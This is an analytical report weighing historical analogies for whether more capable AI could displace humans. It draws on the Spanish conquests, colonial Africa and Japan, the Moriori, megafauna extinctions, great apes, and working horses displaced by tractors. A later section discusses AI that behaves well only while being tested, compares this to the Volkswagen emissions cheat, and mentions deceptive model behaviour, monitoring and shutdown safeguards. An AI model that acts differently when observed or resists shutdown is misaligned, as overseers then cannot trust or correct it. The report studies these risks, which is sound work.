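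At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company, a British trading firm, defeated the ruler of Bengal, who had some 50,000 soldiers. Clive had about 3,000, most of them Indian, and had secretly won over the ruler's commander. The company went on to control most of India. No epidemic had emptied Bengal beforehand, which makes it a better example of a small force taking power than conquests that followed epidemics. Clive could also draw on a century and a half of British experience in Indian trade and politics.

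### Disease, allies and the credit for victory

Barnett thought Kokotajlo had missed the main cause, which was disease. Old World diseases killed up to 90 per cent of the Incas, he argued, and a society that loses so many people effectively stops functioning, because its chain of command is gone and the survivors are sick or hungry. If so, the conquistadors' success is weak evidence of what skill can achieve.

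Kokotajlo replied that a loss of 90 per cent would still have left the Spaniards outnumbered by perhaps 1,000 to one instead of 10,000 to one. He added that Cortés had allied with the Tlaxcalans and captured the emperor before smallpox arrived, and that the epidemic killed Tlaxcalans too. After reading a nineteenth-century history of both conquests, he concluded in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50 per cent.

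His argument about timing is the stronger one in the case of Mexico, though his evidence is weaker than he acknowledges. A commenter objected that historians in the 1830s lacked many documents now available. Some modern historians also doubt that the emperor was really a prisoner in the months before the uprising, because the story suited Cortés so well.

Kokotajlo also compared the epidemics to the Black Death, which killed a huge share of Europeans without letting small bands of adventurers take over their governments. But the Black Death struck all sides in Europe, whereas smallpox killed the Aztecs and their Indigenous enemies and mostly spared the Spaniards, many of whom had survived it as children.

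Both men compared the Spaniards alone with the whole empire, which makes the victory look stranger than it was. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés and his allies had 81,000 to 201,000 fighters at the final siege and the defenders had 80,000 to 300,000, so the two coalitions were roughly similar in size. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall also rejects the idea that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, 2004) thought Restall sometimes attacked straw men, since few modern readers believe the crudest versions of these myths. But the troop numbers at Tenochtitlán are evidence against a version that many people do believe.

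Cortés's allies are less of a problem for Kokotajlo's argument than they first appear. He accepts that they made up about 98 per cent of the army, and winning them over is part of his explanation. He still needs to explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies instead of the other way round. This had not yet happened in 1521, when Tlaxcala had good reason to think it had used the Spaniards to destroy its old enemy. Over the following decades, ships brought more Spaniards while new epidemics kept killing Tlaxcalans. Disease may therefore have mattered less for the victory than for Spain's later rule over its allies. This is an inference, and Kokotajlo found no clear support for it in the history he read. He had expected to find rulers too weakened by disease to rebel, and scored that prediction as somewhere between ambiguous and wrong.

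He also answered the objection that the conquest took decades. He argued that what matters to a threatened society is how long it has a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come later. This test is sensible but hard to apply. Manco Inca had a realistic chance in 1536, four years after the ambush, and his failure was not obvious in advance.

### Where Europeans failed or had to wait

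In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between about 1500 and the late eighteenth century. They expanded by deferring to strong Asian and African states, by dominating seas that land-based rulers cared little about and, in the Americas, with the help of disease. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* notes that the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese were building huge land empires in the same period.

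Sharman's argument fits Albuquerque's career better than Kokotajlo's account of it does. Albuquerque captured Goa and Malacca without the help of an epidemic, so he remains the best of the three examples against Barnett, but he took ports rather than empires. His attack on Aden failed in 1513 and rival merchants continued to use the Red Sea, which contradicts Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean trade by that year. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and the Portuguese later settled at Macau with Chinese permission and paid rent.

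In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed one Spanish governor in 1553 and another in 1598, and then destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Spain recognised the river as a frontier in 1641. The Mapuche had no emperor or capital for the Spanish to capture, and they adopted horses and learned to fight cavalry with long pikes. Kokotajlo thought that better use of pikes was probably the most effective thing the Aztecs could have done to stop the Spaniards. Independent Chile conquered Mapuche territory between 1861 and 1883, more than three centuries after the first Spanish invasion. The Maya were also politically divided and hard to subdue, and their last independent kingdom fell in 1697.

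**Tropical Africa.** For about four centuries, Europeans mostly stayed on the coast, where they bought enslaved people from local rulers. Here, disease hurt the Europeans more than the residents. Between 1817 and 1836, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. Europeans conquered most of the interior only after about 1880, when they had quinine against malaria, steamboats and much faster-firing guns.

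Barnett used Africa as evidence that disease decided the American conquests. Kokotajlo replied that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there did not count against his explanation. Kokotajlo is right that Africa doesn't show European tactics failing on equal terms. But if disease explains the European defeats in Africa, its role in the American victories also has to be considered. Resistance to local disease is part of capability as defined here, so it is unclear which side was more capable in Africa before quinine.

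Italy, which had a modern industrial economy, invaded Ethiopia in the 1890s. Emperor Menelik II had bought large numbers of modern rifles, some of them from Europeans, and at Adwa in 1896 his army of around 100,000 defeated fewer than 20,000 Italian and African troops fighting for Italy. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence, but it invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and occupied the country until 1941.

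**Japan.** Japan expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and restricted the Dutch to a small trading post. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan could no longer dictate the terms of foreign contact, and it soon signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and over foreigners in Japan. But its leaders knew how badly China had fared against Britain, and they had time to copy Western industry, weapons and institutions. By 1911 Japan had regained full control of its tariffs and acquired colonies.

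The cases of Ethiopia and Japan support Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience, since both governments understood their opponents far better than Atahualpa understood Pizarro. They also show that a more capable newcomer's advantage can shrink quickly when its opponents can buy or copy its weapons.

### Why the famous conquests mislead

People remember Cortés because he won, but other Spanish expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States. He and nearly half of his men died there, and the survivors founded no colony. Even in Mexico, Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition two years before Cortés landed.

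Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that 6 to 12 parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If he is right, adding Cortés and Pizarro means that two of 8 to 14 expeditions, or 14 to 25 per cent, toppled an empire. Kokotajlo could fairly object that most of the failed parties never found an empire to attack. He denied cherry-picking his examples, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. That defence works for empires, but smaller and less centralised societies often resisted for longer.

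The accounts themselves also exaggerate. Conquistadors described their victories as astonishing because they wanted royal favour, and others believed them. During a Chinese uprising in Spanish-ruled Manila in 1603, according to Origins, the commander Luis Pérez Dasmariñas told his troops that "25 soldiers are enough for all of China." He led them against a larger force and died in the attack. (The Spaniards and their allies later crushed the uprising and massacred much of the city's Chinese population.)

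Counting expeditions can understate Europeans' eventual success, however, because later expeditions could succeed where earlier ones had failed. Modern humans likewise settled Europe only after early attempts had failed. Most expeditions to North America before 1600 achieved little, yet by 1900 nearly every Indigenous people in the Americas lived under a state founded by Europeans or their descendants.

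The count also depends on when it is made. A count in 1700 would include few large European conquests outside the Americas, while one in 1914 would include most of Africa and much of Asia. Kinkel, in her review of *Empires of the Weak*, stresses that Europeans could dictate terms by force only for a relatively brief period, though an observer in 1914 would have had little reason to expect that period to be brief.

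### Tasmania and the Chatham Islands

The two most severe cases considered here happened on islands, where people had nowhere to retreat. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. Settlers took their hunting grounds, abducted women and killed many people in a war that peaked in the late 1820s. Disease and falling births reduced the population further. The colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many more died. In 1847 it brought the remaining 47 back to the Tasmanian mainland.

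Aboriginal Tasmanian women had children with sealers and settlers, and thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today. For over a century, books wrongly stated that Aboriginal Tasmanians had become extinct when Truganini died in 1876. The earlier population did not survive as a separate society under its own government, so the case falls between absorption and loss of control.

Māori, not Europeans, conquered the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. In 1835, about 900 Māori arrived on a European ship with European muskets. They came from two groups that other Māori had driven from their land. The Moriori numbered roughly 1,700 and had a long-standing law against killing. They met to discuss fighting back and decided to offer peace and a share of their resources instead. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive.

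Moriori and Māori descend from the same Polynesian settlers and had lived apart for only a few centuries, so the difference in capability was in weapons and experience of war. That difference was enough for a Māori group half the size of the Moriori population to take over within months. About 1,000 people in New Zealand now identify as Moriori, and in 2021 parliament passed a law settling their historical claims against the government.

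Among whole peoples whose fate is well documented, at least some descendants nearly always survived. Some smaller peoples probably died out completely, though, and many more lost their languages. Extinction would also look more common if we counted every band or village separately.

### Who regained control

| People or region | Conquest or loss of control | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Aztec Mexico | 1519 to about 1547 | Independence in 1821, mostly under people of Spanish descent |
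| Inca Peru | 1532 to 1572 | Independence in the 1820s, also under people of Spanish descent |
| Mapuche | First invasion in the 1540s; conquest in 1861 to 1883 | No independent state; some land returned |
| Tropical Africa | Mostly about 1880 to 1914 | Mostly independent between 1956 and 1980 |
| Ethiopia | Invasion repelled in 1896; occupied from 1936 | Restored in 1941 |
| Japan | Partial loss through treaties in the 1850s | Complete by 1911 |
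| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 1803 to the 1830s | No self-government; some land returned since 1995 |
| Moriori | 1835 | No self-government; legal settlement in 2021 |

Loss of control was by far the most common outcome, and it was often temporary. Sharman, quoted in Asian Review of Books, concludes that "Europeans didn't win in the end: their empires fell". According to the United Nations, about 750 million people lived in territories without self-government in 1945, and fewer than 2 million do now.

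European rule ended in India and nearly all of Africa, but in Australia, Canada and the United States, settlers' descendants still form most of the population and run the government. The deciding factor seems to have been whether Europeans outnumbered the original inhabitants. In India and most of Africa they remained a small minority and depended on local soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could withdraw their cooperation. Once two world wars had weakened the colonial powers, the local majorities could make colonial rule too expensive to continue. Where disease, violence and mass immigration had turned the original inhabitants into a minority, settlers depended far less on their cooperation.

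## Humans and other animals

Humans had been affecting other large animals for tens of thousands of years before they began clearing gorilla habitat for farmland, and the earlier losses were much worse than those of the great apes. If each affected species counts as a separate case, there are hundreds.

### The loss of the largest mammals

About half of all species of megafauna, or mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, died out between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Two thirds of their genera, or groups of closely related species, also died out. Barnosky (2008), in *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*, counted at least 178 lost species and about 183 survivors. The extinct animals included mammoths, sabre-toothed cats, giant ground sloths and, in Australia, a relative of the wombat that weighed more than a tonne.

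Losses were heaviest where no human species had lived before modern humans arrived:

| Continent | Genera over 44 kg | Share lost | Main period of loss (years ago) | Earlier human species? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | 88% | 50,000 to 32,000 | No |
| South America | 60 | 83% | 12,000 to 8,000 | No |
| North America | 47 | 72% | 15,600 to 11,500 | No |
| Eurasia | 26 | 35% | 48,000 to 23,000, then 14,000 to 10,000 | Yes |
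| Africa | 48 | 21% | No clear peak | Yes |

These figures all come from Barnosky, who counts a genus as lost even if it survived on another continent, as horses did when they disappeared from the Americas.

A common explanation for the low African figure is that animals there had a very long time to adapt to human hunters. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, find it unclear what form that adaptation took. They also suggest that earlier human species may have already eliminated the most vulnerable animals in Africa and southern Asia. If so, the remaining animals were hardier, and the table understates the extinctions that humans and their relatives caused there.

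Size mattered as much as geography. Of 57 plant-eating species that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived, while very few mainland species between 1 and 9 kilograms died out. The extinction rate therefore depends heavily on which animals we count. Barnosky's 178 lost species are half of all large mammals but less than 4 per cent of the total when added to the 4,629 living mammal species he cites. The true share of all mammals is somewhat higher because small species also died out, especially on islands. Anyone who derives a forecast for AI from these losses, as Freitas-Groff does in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, must choose between denominators that differ more than tenfold.

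### Hunting or climate

Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause and that climate contributed little. Their best argument is that ice sheets had advanced and retreated many times during the previous million years, sometimes more severely, without wiping out the largest animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and disappeared from both only after modern humans arrived. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical climates, where the end of an ice age should have done less harm. Horses thrived when Europeans brought them back to North America, so the continent had evidently not become permanently unsuitable for them.

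The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, roughly following the spread of people. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, for example, lasted until about 600 years ago. Svenning and colleagues write that in regions without earlier human species, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the time modern humans arrived. If we include isolated populations, there is at least one exception: the mammoths on St Paul Island, off Alaska, died out about 5,600 years ago, long before the first known human visit, apparently because they ran short of fresh water.

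Hunters could have driven large mammals to extinction without killing many at a time, because large mammals breed slowly. If a population of 10,000 can grow by at most 2 per cent a year and hunters kill 3 per cent, it shrinks by about 1 per cent a year and dies out in roughly 900 years. Such a slow decline is consistent with evidence that people and their prey coexisted for thousands of years in some regions, which would be unlikely if hunters had quickly killed off the animals on each continent.

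Researchers remain deeply divided over whether humans caused the megafauna extinctions, according to *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, a review of 360 papers by Stewart, Peters and colleagues (2025). It cites a 2018 survey in which ecologists tended to blame humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists mostly considered the question unresolved. Neither review comes from a neutral party. Mathew Stewart, first author of the 2025 review, also worked on a study that linked the North American losses to extreme temperature changes rather than overhunting, according to *What killed the megafauna?* in Cosmos. Rhys Lemoine, a co-author of the 2024 review, led a study that reached the opposite conclusion, according to *Destructive by nature?*.

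The North American study compared the number of dated fossils over time with the number of archaeological sites, allowing for errors in the dates. This approach is sensible, but it works less well if a few people did most of the damage. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell 2026) simulates a small founding population that hunts one prey species to extinction. In the simulation, archaeologists would usually date the extinction more accurately than the arrival, because the first people were few and left little behind. Human pressure could therefore look weak or late when it was greatest. But this also makes the hunting hypothesis harder to refute, because a lack of early sites is then only weak evidence against it.

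The evidence also varies by continent:

- In South America, archaeologists examined animal bones from 20 sites and concluded that giant sloths, giant armadillos and relatives of elephants were regular prey, according to Ars Technica's *Megafauna was the meat of choice for South American hunters* (2025). Other researchers still call the cause of the extinctions there inconclusive.
- In Australia, nobody has found a kill site. Researchers had interpreted a cut on a giant kangaroo's shin bone as a sign of butchery, but *Australia's First Peoples* found that someone probably made it after the bone had dried out or turned to fossil. So few remains have secure dates that *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* thinks a handful of new ones could tip the balance either way.

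Surviving species provide a separate check. Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal and found declines in 91 per cent. The largest species were worst affected, and human expansion explained the pattern better than climate did. The study adds new evidence but not an independent opinion, because Juraj Bergman also co-wrote the 2024 review.

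Some recent models attribute the extinctions to both humans and climate. *Quantifying the effects of climate change and human predation* (Timmermann, Venugopal and Raia, 2025) describes simulations in which no megafauna die out without human hunting, but a warming climate speeds up the losses by opening more of Eurasia to people. As in Timmermann's Neanderthal simulations, the result depends on how effective modern humans are assumed to have been. Humans were probably a necessary cause of most of the extinctions, at least outside northern Eurasia. How much climate contributed is still unclear and may differ between species.

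### The great apes

No species of great ape is known to have died out in recorded history, but all seven are endangered or critically endangered. Field workers mostly count nests rather than animals, so the numbers are rough:

| Species | Wild population | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Western gorilla | Somewhat over 300,000 | Falling by nearly 3% a year |
| Eastern gorilla | About 8,000, including just over 1,000 mountain gorillas | Mountain gorillas rising; the rest down by more than half since the mid-1990s |
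| Chimpanzee | 170,000 to 300,000 | Falling; the western subspecies fell by about 80% from 1990 to 2014 |
| Bonobo | At least 15,000 to 20,000 | Falling |
| Bornean orangutan | About 100,000 | Fell by more than 100,000 from 1999 to 2015 |
| Sumatran orangutan | About 14,000 | Falling |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Fewer than 800 | Falling |

There is now roughly one wild great ape for every 10,000 people. If western gorillas keep declining at their current rate, their numbers will halve in about 25 years.

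People hunt apes for meat and clear their forests for farms, oil palms, timber and mines. Disease has also killed many, including an estimated 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of the Congo during an Ebola outbreak in 2002 and 2003. Like the lost megafauna, apes recover slowly. A female orangutan has an infant only about once every seven or eight years, so a small increase in deaths can make a growing population shrink. The people responsible wanted the land or the meat, and few of them wanted to get rid of apes. This is why the comparison appeals to people who worry about a machine whose goals are indifferent to humans.

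The timing of the apes' decline is harder to explain by intelligence alone. Gorillas and chimpanzees shared Africa with *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000 years and were still numerous at the start of the twentieth century. Over the next hundred years, human brains changed little, but the human population grew several times larger and had guns, chainsaws, logging roads and overseas buyers. This supports the objection that apes lost out to accumulated technology and large-scale cooperation rather than to cleverer individuals.

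Mountain gorillas are the exception to the decline. In 1981, around 250 lived in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 2016 there were 604, an average growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Armed rangers patrol the parks, vets treat injured gorillas, and tourists pay large sums to see them. Robbins and colleagues (2011) compared groups accustomed to people, which received the most protection, with groups that were not. The accustomed groups grew by about 4 per cent a year over several decades, while the others shrank slightly.

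This recovery shows that displacement by a more capable species can be partly reversed, even when the weaker one becomes no more capable. But the recovery also supports Russell's description of the gorilla problem, because humans decided that it would happen and could decide otherwise. Bison and wolves have also made large gains in Europe since the 1960s, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater human tolerance.

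### Numerous but not in control

Measured by abundance, domesticated animals did very well. People keep about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627. According to *Circling the drain*, domesticated animals made up 76 per cent of the mass of land vertebrates, excluding birds and amphibians, in 2015. Humans made up 23 per cent and wildlife 1 per cent. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* counts only mammals, including marine ones, and gives 1.8 per cent for wild land mammals and 3.6 per cent for marine mammals. Humans and their livestock account for the other 95 per cent or so.

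Comparisons with the distant past are much less certain. *Circling the drain* puts the total 11,000 years ago at 300 million tonnes, nearly all of it wild, and the total in 2015 at 1,850 million. If these figures are right, wild mass fell by about 94 per cent while the total grew sixfold. But *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people quote such estimates without their large uncertainties. If there were more wild herbivores than researchers have assumed, the total grew by less and the wild decline was steeper.

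Cattle show why population is a poor measure of how a group has fared. They are numerous, but people decide where most of them live, which of them breed and when they die. Under this report's definitions, cattle have lost control, and more completely than gorillas have. People maintain this control because cattle are useful, which is also why there are so many of them.

### Does intelligence predict displacement?

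Humans are the most intelligent animals and have displaced more species than any other, but Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that superior intelligence is not the key factor in extinctions. Their example is the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, when the spread of land plants may have helped cause a mass extinction that removed about three quarters of all species. On one account, deeper roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which washed into the sea and fed huge blooms of algae. When the algae decayed, they used up the oxygen in the water.

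Plants have no brains, so if the account is right, intelligence is not necessary for causing extinctions. But the case is weak evidence about whether intelligent species usually destroy others. It also differs greatly from an encounter between two groups, since it involved a whole kingdom of life over millions of years. Geologists have also proposed other causes, including volcanoes.

Islands provide closer comparisons. Blackburn and colleagues (2004) studied 220 oceanic islands and found that birds were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of foreign predatory mammal, such as rats and cats, had become established after European colonisation. The number of these predator species did not predict how many of the remaining bird species were threatened. Blackburn and colleagues suggested that the most vulnerable species had already gone. If so, a survey of today's birds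 would miss the harm the predators had done.

A species can wipe out others without being more intelligent than they are. After the Second World War, brown tree snakes reached Guam, probably in military cargo, and eliminated most of the island's forest birds. They were also largely responsible for the loss of its crows, which belong to one of the most intelligent families of birds. A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has done even more damage, and about 90 species are presumed extinct because of it.

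Richards and colleagues say they know of no species other than humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. It is debatable whether rats and dingoes count as non-human examples, because people carried both to new places. Rats have wiped out snails and large flightless insects on islands. Svenning and colleagues note that thylacines, striped marsupial predators, disappeared from mainland Australia at about the time people introduced dingoes.

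The victims of all these newcomers had never met anything like them. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains that most predators don't cause extinctions because prey evolve defences as predators improve, and when prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. A predator can escape both limits if it enters a new environment and eats several kinds of food, because it can then wipe out a rare species while living on common ones. Humans did this on every continent they reached. Steinhardt adds that they coordinated well and used tools, but leaves open whether more intelligent species often drive out less intelligent ones.

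The closest evidence comes from research on brain size. Daniel Sol and colleagues examined hundreds of cases in which people had released birds (2005) or mammals (2008) outside their native range, and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. John Drake (2007) found no such link in fish. These studies measure whether a newcomer survives, not whether it displaces other species, and brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. For evidence on resident species, Steinhardt cites Dembitzer and colleagues (2022), who found that mammals with larger brains were less likely to die out during the megafauna extinctions. Intelligence seems to help both newcomers and residents cope with a changed environment, but these findings don't show that more intelligent animals tend to take over.

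Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They don't farm mice, and no mouse population depends on what chimpanzees decide. Much the same is true of dolphins and fish, or elephants and antelopes. Except where humans are involved, it is very hard to find one species controlling another in nature, though such control should be common if greater intelligence reliably produced it.

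### A threshold that only humans crossed

Someone who finds the gorilla comparison convincing could reasonably reply that human power may come from cumulative culture, in which each generation starts with what earlier ones learned and adds to it. Chimpanzees can learn from each other to crack nuts with stones, but there is little sign that the technique improves much over the centuries. Humans went from stones to spears, boats, farms and rifles. If control over other species requires knowledge that builds up in this way, being smarter than a mouse would not be enough to give a chimpanzee control over mice, and clever animals that failed to dominate others are poor comparisons.

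The megafauna record partly supports this. Barnosky notes that other human species lived alongside Eurasia's large animals for at least 400,000 years without causing significant extinctions, although some were capable hunters. The heavy losses came only with *H. sapiens*. But the change seems to have been gradual. Svenning and colleagues suggest that earlier human species may have begun to reduce the number of large animals in Africa millions of years ago, and extinctions under *H. sapiens* continued for tens of thousands of years as populations grew and techniques improved. Neanderthals also passed on a culture, so they are hard to place on either side of a sharp line.

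The reply also leaves only one species past the threshold, so the mammoths, the gorillas and the cattle are no longer separate tests of what capability does. Because all these cases involve humans, they can tell us a lot about humans but very little about more capable groups in general. And since humans already have cumulative culture, the gap between humans and gorillas would be a good guide to the gap between AI and humans only if there is another threshold of similar importance beyond it.

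## Horses, inventions and institutions as alternative comparisons

Working horses in the United States were once as useful to people as cattle are now, but their numbers collapsed when engines took over their work. Some economists see this as a warning for human workers. Other writers prefer to compare AI with past inventions, or with the states and companies that already outperform individual people.

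### Horses and engines

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance just as horse labour had. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, 2015) takes up his comparison. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. Those 60 years of growth would have given people in 1900 a reason not to worry about the future of horses.

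The internal combustion engine reversed the trend. The number of horses and mules on US farms fell by 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. The decline sped up from about 3 per cent a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6 per cent in the 1940s and 10 per cent after 1950. Meanwhile, the number of tractors on farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

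Most of the early decline in horse numbers required no killing. If a working horse lives for 20 years, about 5 per cent of a constant population dies each year, so owners can shrink it by 3 per cent a year by breeding fewer horses. Slaughter mattered more later. In 1940 the number of horses and mules killed for animal food in federally inspected plants equalled 6 per cent of that year's fall in the number on farms. In 1956 it equalled 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

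Tractors made horses' work worth less, even though the horses were as strong as ever. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to feed and look after, and does work the farmer would otherwise pay $150 for. The horse is worth keeping. If a tractor can do the same work for $75, the horse's work is worth only $75 too, and the farmer loses $25 a year by keeping it. These figures are invented, but Csorba cites a 1943 study in which tractors cut the operating costs of some tasks by up to half compared with mules. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) raises the question of what would happen to people without property if their work, too, were worth less than the cost of supporting them.

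Economists often answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines do everything better, it still pays to give people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. This is true, but it guarantees only that the weaker party's work is worth something, which may not be enough to live on. The principle also applied to horses. In the 1950s many southern farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco still used horses or mules because they could not afford a tractor. But about two thirds of the American farms that used these animals in 1956 worked them for fewer than ten days that year, and the number of horses and mules kept falling.

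### Why humans might fare better

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought Leontief had missed several differences between humans and horses, the most important being people's desire for human contact. Audiences want to watch human actors and athletes, and good teachers and therapists form bonds with the people they help. This preference may be weaker than it looks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that some people already have AI romantic partners and that a growing number describe AI models as close friends. People could still sell one another coaching and theatre tickets, but they would also need land, energy and food, and the paper warns that AI systems might outcompete them for such resources.

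People can also switch to work that machines can't yet do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected plenty of such work until at least 2025, but accepted that human labour might eventually decline as horse labour had. Drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones. They argue that AI, by contrast, could compete for nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs displaced workers would otherwise take.

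Rising wages would not rule out later displacement. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a model, inspired by Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A likely reason is that machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable while those tasks limit total output. Once too few of these tasks are left to employ everyone, workers must compete with machines, and their pay falls towards the cost of a machine. The number of horses likewise grew for decades alongside the railways before engines replaced them.

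Unlike horses, people can own the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggested that the public could share the returns, as Alaskans share part of their state's oil revenue. Alaska's fund paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014, about an eighth of the official poverty line for a single Alaskan, so a dividend that replaced wages would have to be many times larger. Most people also own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014. Ownership also depends on institutions that enforce it. The Mapuche and the Moriori had land but lost it to newcomers strong enough to ignore their claims.

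The last two differences Brynjolfsson and McAfee list between people and horses are that people can vote for redistribution and can revolt if they don't get it. These are real advantages, but both work partly because governments need the people who vote and protest. A government would have much less to fear from a general strike if machines did the work, and less to fear from a mutiny if they also did the fighting.

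### Past inventions

People have feared the effects of machines on work for at least two centuries. The Luddites protested against textile machinery in the 1810s, Keynes predicted "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1964 a group of scientists and social theorists warned President Lyndon Johnson that production would need ever less human labour. Yet real wages and the number of jobs in industrialised countries have risen fairly steadily since the mid-nineteenth century. Nuclear weapons caused much greater fears, but humanity has so far survived them.

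If AI belongs with these inventions, the record is reassuring because none has caused human extinction, though if one had, nobody would be alive to record it. The record is also much weaker evidence if we count only inventions that could plausibly have killed everyone, because there have been very few.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which are normal technologies but important ones. They reject the view of AI as a separate species and expect its largest effects to take decades, because people first have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners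 saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, whose developers needed more than two decades because mistakes on real roads have such serious consequences.

Like others who object to the gorilla comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to technology rather than biology. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect those people to keep up in most important tasks. People can adopt AI, much as the Mapuche adopted horses and Japan copied Western industry, whereas gorillas could not adopt rifles and chainsaws.

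Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction calls for a stricter test than most persuasion studies use. Participants in those studies only report a belief or give a small sum to charity, which many people do voluntarily.

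Every invention in the comparison lacked goals of its own. A steam engine could explode, and its owner could use it to ruin a competitor, but it could not try to prevent anyone from shutting it down. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, which does not follow. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because something with goals of its own, such as an invading army, can also advance slowly.

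Narayanan and Kapoor answer the concern about goals by arguing that organisations won't give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, the owner will shut it down and redesign it. This gradual approach should catch a system that misunderstands its instructions, but it might not catch one that behaves well only because people are testing it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and regulators took years to discover this. People wrote that software deliberately, whereas the worry about AI is that a system might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

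Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They consider it an engineering problem, and expect developers to detect it by examining a system's internals and monitoring it with other AI. Past inventions provide no record of how well this works, because none of them hid its faults on its own initiative. They would also limit what a system can reach and add automatic shutdowns, so that safety does not depend on the system having good goals. This is a better argument, because these safeguards could work even if the deception goes unnoticed, as long as the limits hold.

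In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to repeatedly improve their own design. They still expect outside obstacles, such as regulation and the slow pace of organisational change, to limit what such systems could do. Their original essay doesn't cover military AI, where competition could give governments a strong reason to remove safeguards. It also doesn't address what would follow the fairly advanced AI it describes, so it is better evidence about the next few decades than about whether humans will stay in control indefinitely.

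### States and companies

People have created states and companies, which pursue goals and outperform any individual. No single person could build an airliner or run a national railway. But even the East India Company depended on its Indian soldiers, and after many of them rebelled in 1857, the British government took over its territories.

Individuals have given up much control to states and companies, yet in many countries they live longer and more comfortably than people did before modern states and companies existed. An optimist could conclude that humans can live alongside more capable entities.

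Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of its national income goes to labour, so companies have to produce things ordinary people want and can pay for. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even autocracies need some popular support. Governments built schools and extended political rights to get an educated workforce and a motivated army.

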